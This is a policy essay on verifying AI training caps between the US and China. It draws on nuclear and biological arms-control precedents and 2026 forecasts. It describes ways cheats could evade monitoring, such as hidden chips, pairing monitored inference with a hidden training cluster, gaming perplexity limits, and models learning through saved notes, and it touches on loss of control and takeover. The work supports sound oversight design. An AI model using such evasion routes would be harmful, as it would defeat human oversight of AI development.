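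The European Commission has had powers to evaluate general-purpose models since August, but its questions to both companies followed these admissions. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was planning formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research puts internal testing beyond its reach.

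Each of these intrusions had a victim outside the company, with its own logs and reasons to complain. Such incidents should be easier for outsiders to discover than most violations of a training limit. A forbidden run inside a developer's own data centre or an extra copy of the weights on a drive affects no other organisation's computers.

### Cases that never came to light

All of these cases are known because somebody revealed them. The number of known cases is a poor guide to the number that occurred, because it leaves out successful concealments and the known cases don't show what share of incidents outsiders eventually learn about. Ten known cases would imply about eleven in all if outsiders learn of nine incidents in ten, but a hundred if they learn of only one in ten.

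The average delay among the cases known today is also shorter than the true average, because an incident from June 2026 that a company reveals in 2027 is not yet in the record. This bias is greatest for the most recent period, when models have been most capable.

Motives would also differ under an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI broke no treaty by training their internal models, and both were asking for more oversight when they published their loss curves. A government that had secretly exceeded a cap would face sanctions or worse if it confessed, and it could punish employees who spoke to journalists. But companies in 2026 had few reporting duties and no resident inspectors. An agreement would add both, which might shorten some of the delays above.

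No government has been publicly confirmed to have secretly trained a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that none has, because a successful secret run would also go unconfirmed. Older treaties are more informative about hidden violations, since investigators sometimes uncovered them years later and could work out what inspectors had missed.

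## What past arms control inspections show

Investigators have had decades to find out what arms control inspectors missed. The cases most relevant to a training cap are those where the banned item or activity was small, buried, or hard to tell from lawful work.

### Seven inspections or three

Governments spent eight years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Verification was the most persistent obstacle, according to the US State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In 1956 Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin argued that inspectors were unnecessary because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. In 1958 scientists from both sides designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They agreed that inspectors would still need to visit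 some sites, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

The dispute then narrowed to the number of visits. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By the end of 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy promised any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). In February 1963 Washington came down to seven, but Moscow would accept only two or three. A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western offer of about 30 visits over seven years, which also failed.

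American negotiators insisted that the number of inspections had to be based on what instruments could detect. Better seismology explains some of the fall from 20 to seven, but Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 unexplained events in a year, and one was a secret test. Inspecting three of them at random would give a 3% chance of finding the test, and inspecting seven would give a 7% chance. The value of either quota therefore depended on inspectors choosing the most suspicious events, and on potential cheats fearing that they would.

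In the summer of 1963, negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed Partial Test Ban Treaty and finished it in under two weeks. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect them. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and kept developing new warheads. A training cap that covered only the runs outsiders can easily detect would probably have a similar effect, pushing developers towards post-training and smaller clusters.

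The treaty also bans peaceful nuclear explosions, because verifiers could not reliably distinguish them from weapons tests. Inference-only verification similarly forbids harmless training so that the verifier does not have to recognise harmful training.

### Measuring a limit from a distance

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest precedent for a FLOP cap on training runs. It allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, so verifiers had to estimate the size of an explosion as well as detect it.

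Seismologists estimated the power of Soviet nuclear tests by measuring the waves that the explosions sent through the ground. They had worked out the conversion from wave size to explosive power mainly at the Nevada test site, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better, so the same explosion looked larger there, and American critics took the readings as evidence of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) demanded "ironclad" verification, and in 1987 the Reagan administration reported a likely violation.

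About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Because any measurement has random error, a country testing at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit about half the time. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes that the two governments had allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since weapon designers could not predict the exact power of a device.

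Calibration reduced the uncertainty in estimates of the size of nuclear tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and Soviet engineers detonated chemical explosives of known size nearby. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site by recording how the shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. Governments could calibrate AI monitoring in a similar way by letting each other's experts take measurements during a lawful training run of known size. Kimpson and colleagues had no such measurements and had to simulate a data centre's power draw.

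Outside estimates of training compute have similar errors, and Epoch AI's were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But a developer can count its own operations during a run, so it has less excuse for an accidental breach than a bomb designer had. Weapons programmes also needed many tests, so a country that kept exceeding the limit gave the verifier more evidence each time, whereas a developer might need to break a training cap only once.

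The most worrying way to cheat was to muffle a nuclear test by detonating the bomb in a large enough cavity, which could make its low-frequency seismic signal up to 70 times weaker. American government analysts thought in 1988 that nobody could do this credibly above 10 kilotons. Between roughly 1 and 10 kilotons, the verifier would need seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and below that the analysts found no convincing evidence that seismologists could identify a muffled test. Outsiders' ability to find data centres similarly declines as the number of chips falls from 10,000 to 100.

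Daley describes how opponents of a complete ban used the possibility of muffling as a political argument, stressing the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Doubt about very small tests persists. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force, although it has a network of about 300 sensor stations. NIPP (2025), an American think tank, quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield. The department did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019.

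### Launchers and warheads

Warheads are small and easy to move, and their designs are secret. American and Soviet negotiators therefore began by limiting missiles, launchers such as silos and submarine tubes, and later bombers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the two sides made these easier to count. Some treaties forbade nets over mobile missiles and required states to open roofs so that satellites could see inside. Under the 1991 START treaty, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so counting missiles gave a warhead total.

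Chips and data centres are like launchers because they are large, expensive and necessary for the work. Weights are like warheads because they are small, secret and ultimately what the agreement is about. Compute accounting resembles START's counting rule because it treats each chip's capacity as available for forbidden training unless the operator shows otherwise.

Stored warheads are a poor comparison for copied model weights. A stored warhead needs a missile or bomber to reach its target, so treaties could leave it uncounted at tolerable risk, whereas a copied model needs only the dozen or so chips that will hold it. Each new warhead also needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but copying weights uses up no material. Two countries with thousands of warheads each could tolerate miscounting a few, but a single uncounted copy of a dangerous model might be enough for a loss of control.

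American and Russian inspectors watched the exits of three missile plants instead of inspecting the production lines. Each country sent about 30 monitors to live beside the other's plant. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors stayed outside one Russian factory for two decades and X-rayed any container big enough for a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Network taps apply the same idea to data centres. But missile inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, whereas a pocket-sized drive can hold a trillion-weight model.

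#### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

If countries agreed to dismantle warheads, an inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would help, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a device called an information barrier, in which a computer between the detector and the inspector would analyse the radiation and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure that the computer leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green. The sealed room in Cankaya's design, with separate computers for each side, has to meet the same two requirements.

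In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without recording secret data that a computer would have to protect. An inspector would fire neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 600 reach another, the host would secretly load the first with a count of 700 and the second with 400 before the test. A genuine warhead would then bring every detector to 1,000, so the inspector would learn nothing about its design, while a fake would produce uneven totals.

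The host might cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead both sides accept as real. A host who had adjusted one set would have a 50% chance of exposure each time, and so less than one chance in a thousand of escaping detection over ten rounds. Researchers later tested the principle on blocks of steel and aluminium, but no treaty has used it.

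A hash does the same job for weights far more easily. But like the neutron test, it works only on what the owner presents, and even a perfect warhead test would not reveal a warhead in an undeclared bunker.

### Inspection at scale

Some inspection systems have run for decades:

| System | What inspectors check | Size | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, United States and Russia, 2011 to 2026 | Deployed missiles and bombers, and the warheads on them | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side, 328 in all | Warheads in storage |
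| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons stocks and commercial chemical plants | Destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents; around 240 plant inspections in a normal year | Undeclared stocks |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material in civilian use | About 3,000 inspections and other visits a year, for about $150 million in 2022 | Undeclared plants |

The IAEA times its inspections using an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into a weapon. According to Baker, this usually means inspecting every one, three or twelve months. For the most sensitive materials, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's cap in under three hours, so by the same logic inspectors would have to return within that time. Instruments would therefore have to do most of the monitoring. Cost is a smaller problem, since the IAEA's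 whole verification budget for 2022 was about 5% of the price of the chips in one such site.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq, which let inspectors into its declared facilities while it worked on a bomb in secret ones, and came close to succeeding by the early 1990s. Governments responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. Deleting a forbidden model from a data centre leaves no comparable residue.

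Declarations can help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Baker cites Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria told the agency it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. An AI agreement that made operators account for every chip would give inspectors similar chances to catch contradictions.

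Inspection powers are less useful if governments never use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has taken place. A government that requests one publicly accuses another, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement might work better if it required the inspecting agency to make a set number of surprise visits each year, so that no single visit amounted to an accusation.

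Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each nuclear system. This is good evidence that thorough inspection works, although undetected cheating would not appear in the record. The strong systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. US-Russian relations have since deteriorated. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), and China was never a party to it.

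*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that AI researchers often mix two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian industry stays civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. A US-Chinese training cap would combine the two, because each rival would check the other's commercial industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, since its inspectors visit commercial plants in both countries.

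### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

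In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some independent scientists found plausible, but American intelligence suspected a weapons plant. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, defected to Britain and described it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Scientists then mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found them along a narrow line downwind of the laboratory.

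The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a very large scale for more than 15 years, although satellites could photograph the buildings. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected from the weapons programme, revealed more than any image could, which supports the case for protecting AI whistleblowers. But a secret training run would need far fewer people than that programme did, so there would be fewer potential defectors.

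Biological plants are hard to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI data centres between biological plants and missile silos: they are large and visible, but the same machines do lawful and forbidden work. Dual-use sites can still be inspected, as chemical plants are. Politics also played a part in the failure to set up biological inspections. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for years, arguing over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft.

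### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Comparisons between computing power and uranium are common in AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews these comparisons and notes that chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect than copying smaller files. That helps at a data centre with a metered network link, but not once a copy is outside.

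Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an unexplained stock is suspicious in itself, whereas thousands of AI chips could belong to a bank, a university or a film studio. But the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, while more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium. The record therefore supports controls on new chips better than controls on finished models. Baker's fairly optimistic conclusion covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on years of preparation, including inspection methods that protect secrets.

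### How much certainty is enough

Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, defined effective verification in 1988 as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, a treaty can be sound even if some cheating goes unnoticed. For example, a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries that had thousands.

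Whether a training cap meets the standard depends on how far it is below the amount of compute at which dangerous abilities appear. If they appeared only at 10^26 FLOP, a verifier whose estimates were wrong by a factor of ten could still enforce a cap of 10^24 well enough. Nobody knows the actual threshold, and better algorithms keep lowering it. Nitze's definition also requires time to respond, and an audit after the run would not leave any.

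Daley describes how the demand for certainty can defeat an agreement. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that both sides test in advance how much each check detects and how much information it leaks, and base any demand for more access on the results.

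Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to avoid designing for the worst case. They accept that governments cannot ignore such cases, but say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can encourage harmful reactions. Several AI verification protocols deliberately assume a very capable and determined cheat. This is a good way to find flaws in a design, but if governments refuse to sign until a protocol can catch such a cheat, they could repeat the test ban dispute, in which disagreement over a few extra inspections left underground testing without any limit for another decade.

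Their advice is harder to follow for loss of control than for missiles, because one undetected violation could be irreversible. It suits a cap set far below the level expected to be dangerous, where the verifier can tolerate missing small breaches, but not custody of a model that is already dangerous, where a single missing copy is the worst case.

On 24 November 2026, twelve experts, including Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on what the United States and China could check. It first turns broad goals into concrete claims that a verifier could test, which the 2023 pause letter had failed to do. It then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Most of the proposed checks on training fit these categories. Audits and resident evaluators are oversight,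 re-execution and zero-knowledge methods provide proof, and network taps and features built into chips are infrastructure.

The approaches require different kinds of trust. Oversight can begin soonest, but a rival has to trust the overseers. Proofs avoid that requirement but cover only recorded work, so a verifier would still need the infrastructure to find unrecorded work. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing. They also consider how the two countries could develop the mechanisms together, so that neither has to trust the other's inventions.

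Before there was a treaty to verify, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for detecting nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI verification cannot take that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

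## Expert estimates of how long a training limit would hold

Nobody has yet enforced a training limit, so any figure for how long one would last is a forecast. Most of the published figures come from the forecasters behind Plan A, who also want governments to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and only its later effects as predictions. It draws on talks with experts at AI companies, tabletop exercises and a model of how AI abilities grow. It predicts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, a range too wide to tell whether a given delay would be long enough.

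### Chips that escape monitoring

In Plan A, the United States and China trace at least 98.5% of AI chips, which leaves up to 1.5% undeclared. The optimistic end of the forecasters' 80% confidence interval is 0.1% undeclared.

The undeclared share limits what every other check can achieve. Suppose a country hides a fraction h of its chips, and checks on the rest slow forbidden training by a factor of s. If the country cheated with all its chips, it could do forbidden training at this fraction of full speed:

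h + (1 − h) ÷ s

| Slowdown on monitored chips | Speed left if 1.5% are hidden | Speed left if 0.1% are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 times | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If 1.5% of chips are hidden, slowing the others by much more than a factor of 100 gains little, because at that point the hidden chips already provide most of the remaining training capacity. If only 0.1% are hidden, checks that slow training by a factor of 1,000 are worthwhile.

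Bandwidth limits alone may fall well short of either target. The developers of Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them once every 30 training steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-weight model, a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would slow training only about tenfold. Monitored sites would then be a much bigger loophole than hidden ones. But nobody has shown that the method works at that size or across thousands of racks.

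The formula also assumes that hidden and monitored chips work separately, but an operator could cheat by combining them. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, so the monitored chips could generate the practice attempts while a small hidden cluster updated the weights. The operator could then send the new weights back to the monitored chips over a connection that the verifier had left fast enough to receive video. To prevent this, the verifier would have to limit incoming as well as outgoing data.

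Chip smuggling gives some idea of how hard it would be to trace 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations directly support nearly 300,000. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Beijing may know where these chips are and could declare them, but a verifier who doubted its declaration would have to find them without its help.

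Plan A forecasts that the undeclared share of chips will shrink as the world makes more. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 660,000 undeclared ones would be 0.3% of that. The estimate therefore depends more on joint control of new production than on tracing old chips. If production grows more slowly, or the two governments take control of it later, the undeclared share could be much larger.

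#### What a hidden project could do

According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate, and gain a decisive advantage from it. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Legal developers have hundreds of times as much computing power, which the forecasters treat as a key driver of progress.

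By the formula used earlier for breakout times, the same 500,000 chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 33 minutes, and reach 10^26 in just over two days and 10^27 in about 23 days. These times are for single training runs, while the decade is the time needed for a long research programme leading to superintelligence. The decade is reassuring only if a dangerous model requires that programme. A government that thinks one run of 10^27 FLOP might produce a model beyond human control has about three weeks to respond.

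Companies that have declared all their chips could still hide how they use them. Lifland (2026), one of the Plan A forecasters, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computing. This applies even to rules that don't mention computing, such as a delay before a company uses its newest model internally. Lifland therefore wants companies to publish how they divide their computing and outside auditors to verify the figures.

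The accuracy of those audits is uncertain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method would not hold up against companies trying to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, it is four times the share that would escape the search for hidden chips by Plan A's estimate.

### Better algorithms and the decay of caps

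A FLOP cap would weaken over time even if no one hid chips. Scher and colleagues cite an older estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If that rate held for four years, a developer could stay under a fixed cap and train a model that would have taken about 80 times the limit at the start.

The time before a cap stops working depends on its margin, M, which is how many times more computation a dangerous model would need today than the cap allows. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

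years = log M ÷ log r

The first column below assumes that limits on research halve the pace of progress, and the last column assumes that AI-automated research doubles it. Both rates were chosen to show how much the result depends on the pace of progress.

| Margin today | 1.7-fold a year | Threefold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times | 8.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
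| 1,000 times | 12.6 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

If training a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, MIRI's cap leaves a 100-fold margin. Nobody knows the true margin, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, each tenfold error in it changes the estimate of how long the cap would hold by only about two years. An error in the assumed pace of research matters at least as much.

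Newer evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has sped up, but it doesn't give a yearly rate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year in the pre-training loss that OpenAI published. Loss also falls when a company uses more computation or better data, so this doesn't show how much algorithms contributed. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is also consistent with fast algorithmic progress, because xAI reportedly used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. But companies differ in many ways, and two are too few to establish a trend.

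#### Lower caps and limits on research

MIRI proposes lowering the caps over time and restricting the research that makes them obsolete. Lowering the caps would work only for a limited time. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to reach the training cap. If training efficiency tripled every year for four years, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in nine days. To restore the original protection, governments would have to cut the cluster limit to about a fifth of one chip. Long before then, they would be trying to police ordinary servers and expensive desktop machines.

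An agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on restricting research. But research is harder to check than training, because a new idea may fit on a page and researchers could lawfully use an existing model to help find it. Governments would also have to watch what scientists read, write and discuss. A contributor to Plan A, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks there are cheap ways to slow algorithmic progress, but that stopping it could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

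Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes publishing all AI research, so that each government could see what the other's companies were doing, and having companies improve models mainly by using more monitored computing. It concedes that a covert project could immediately use any breakthrough. To reduce the benefit to such a project, the two governments would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale.

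Critics worry that a small laboratory could discover a way to build dangerous AI with little computing power. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a forum discussion, one participant replies that such leaps have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The participant would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. It might well do so, because the scenario has billions of AI systems as capable as human geniuses working by the mid-2030s. The companies would run them under supervision, and many would work on alignment, but past failures by human researchers are weak evidence of what so many systems could discover.

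#### A cap on results

Governments could also limit a measure of the finished model. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss. The limit would not loosen as pre-training algorithms improved, because a more efficient run would reach it with less computation.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit but consider other proposals better. A developer could game the measure, for example by training a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it would stay within the limit, but it would still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that results are also hard to compare between laboratories. A verifier would have to test the model itself, whereas computation leaves records that somebody else can sample.

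### When the checks could be ready

Estimates of when verification would be ready range from now to ten years away, largely because they concern different checks. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today with essentially no preparation, although preparing would make the rules cheaper and more effective. They have in mind auditors whom companies must admit by law. The tools for Plan A, which have to work between rival states, would take one to two years, according to an Astral Codex Ten article whose writer helped with the plan and has recommended grants to organisations building the tools. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure chips would take two to five years. Peigné and colleagues gave the longest estimate, six to ten years, for custom verification chips.

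Manufacturers keep shipping chips without built-in security features. If secure chips took until 2029, nearly all of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the Plan A scenario would lack these features, and engineers would have to add devices to old machines or monitor them from outside.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum essay, suggests that governments could act before verification tools are perfect. It lists several measures, such as wiping chips' memory every few minutes or repeating enough of a model's work to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of its output. The author thinks any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Governments would need about a year to introduce the measures, and the author guesses that developers would need at least another year to get around them. That would give governments about two years in all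 to build something better.

Experiments have not reached either level. Amodo Design expects wiping one tray to take 43 minutes, too long to repeat every few minutes. Rinberg and colleagues limited hidden messages to less than 0.5% of one model's traffic, which is still up to 50 times the proposed limit. Rerunning the model's computations exactly might close the gap. The second year in the essay's estimate also depends on AI not speeding up the search for ways around the checks, which is questionable because companies already use AI for much of their research.

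Existing commercial technology may also make the checks look more ready than they are. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use on a four-point scale. Fifteen build on an existing commercial product or service, but Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that was running the model itself. A second rater scored a random sample, and the two agreed fairly well (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings are judgements, and Ansari did not test the mechanisms against a state.

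The blogger David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if governments wanted to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. David says better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. By this reasoning, delays in building those tools would make a pause more expensive but not impossible.

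### Inference-only checks first

Plan A's forecasters would prepare inference-only verification first and training verification later. Inference-only checks are simpler, and *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that a pause might need less political will if governments could show that their chips were running only inference.

The same author doubts that this requires clever cryptography. Governments could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together to run an approved model. That might work for a limited service, but owners would have to move their chips there or buy new ones, and tens of millions of chips are already in commercial data centres around the world.

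In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warned against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, the simpler approach, but did not call it useless or argue for rushing to training verification.

Plan A's schedule supports Lui's warning. In its scenario, the US and China reach a deal in 2029 and supervised training of stronger models begins in the early 2030s, so the governments would need training verification within a few years of signing. The proof of concept that Peigné and colleagues describe would alone take about three years. If engineers started work on training verification only after a halt began, they would probably finish too late, and the governments would have to extend the halt or let training resume without adequate checks. Governments can use inference-only verification first without delaying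 research on training verification.

One suggestion in the discussion under *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is to audit finished models until training verification is ready. This would let training continue, but inspectors would see a forbidden model only after it had been trained.

#### If models learn while in use

Most companies now update a model's weights between versions. If a future model changed its weights continually as it worked, every conversation would involve some training, so an inference-only rule would ban the product. Companies would press for an exception, and any exception large enough for useful learning might also allow forbidden training.

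Training verification would in principle allow a model that keeps training while deployed, but a cap is hard to apply to a run with no end. If a service with 100,000 H100s used 1% of them to update its model, those 1,000 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit on further training of old models, in 28 hours. The verifier would need a rule for adding up updates over months and across copies. Checks on training and weights would both miss a model that learns by saving notes for itself, since its weights never change.

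Growth in post-training also creates a problem for inference-only verification. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of using more inference depend on whether it serves customers or feeds a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. An inspector can check answers served to customers against an approved model. But a laboratory could also use approved inference to produce millions of worked examples for training elsewhere. Every calculation would pass inspection, even though together they would make up most of a training run.

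Under training verification, the verifier could count that inference towards the run if the agreement defined it as training and the records showed where the examples went. Negotiators have good reason to settle the definition early, because a company that had built its business on a narrower one would resist changing it.

### Domestic limits or a deal with China

In the Plan A story, an international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues have since written that it may be better to regulate domestically first. American limits would also slow China to some extent, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

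The delay from such a limit may be short. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of computing that companies use to improve AI at 15%, from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by only a year. That would be a cut of about three-quarters from the 64% in their example of a company that has not slowed down. They say the cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and have little confidence in its details.

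Whether a domestic slowdown is enough depends partly on how long researchers need to learn to control stronger models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as implying that the right domestic choices could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

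A company could start a pause without any government. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier laboratory stop its training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, so it would not have to write rules for everyone. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had followed, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Better verification would help by letting rivals prove that they had stopped.

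A deal with China could follow either course, and trade might help bring it about. The United States could offer to relax its controls on chip exports in return for inspections, or threaten to tighten them. But if smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, the threat is weaker than it looks from the export rules. Plan A relies more on shared benefits, and would give other countries data centres, access to the models and a share of the resulting wealth if they followed the rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends the smaller step of using the existing US-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures.

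Such a deal might not last as long as the technical estimates allow. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims for the work that the deal makes possible to be finished within a decade or two, before a political crisis, a hidden project or cheaper training ends the deal.

A government might instead refuse any deal because it concludes that checking will never be good enough. Ansari's ratings support that conclusion for checks on the use of AI, but Ansari rated each mechanism separately, and a cheat would face several at once. Verification would also be a problem without a deal, because the United States would still have to verify its own companies' limits and would know about China only what satellites, customs records and informants revealed.
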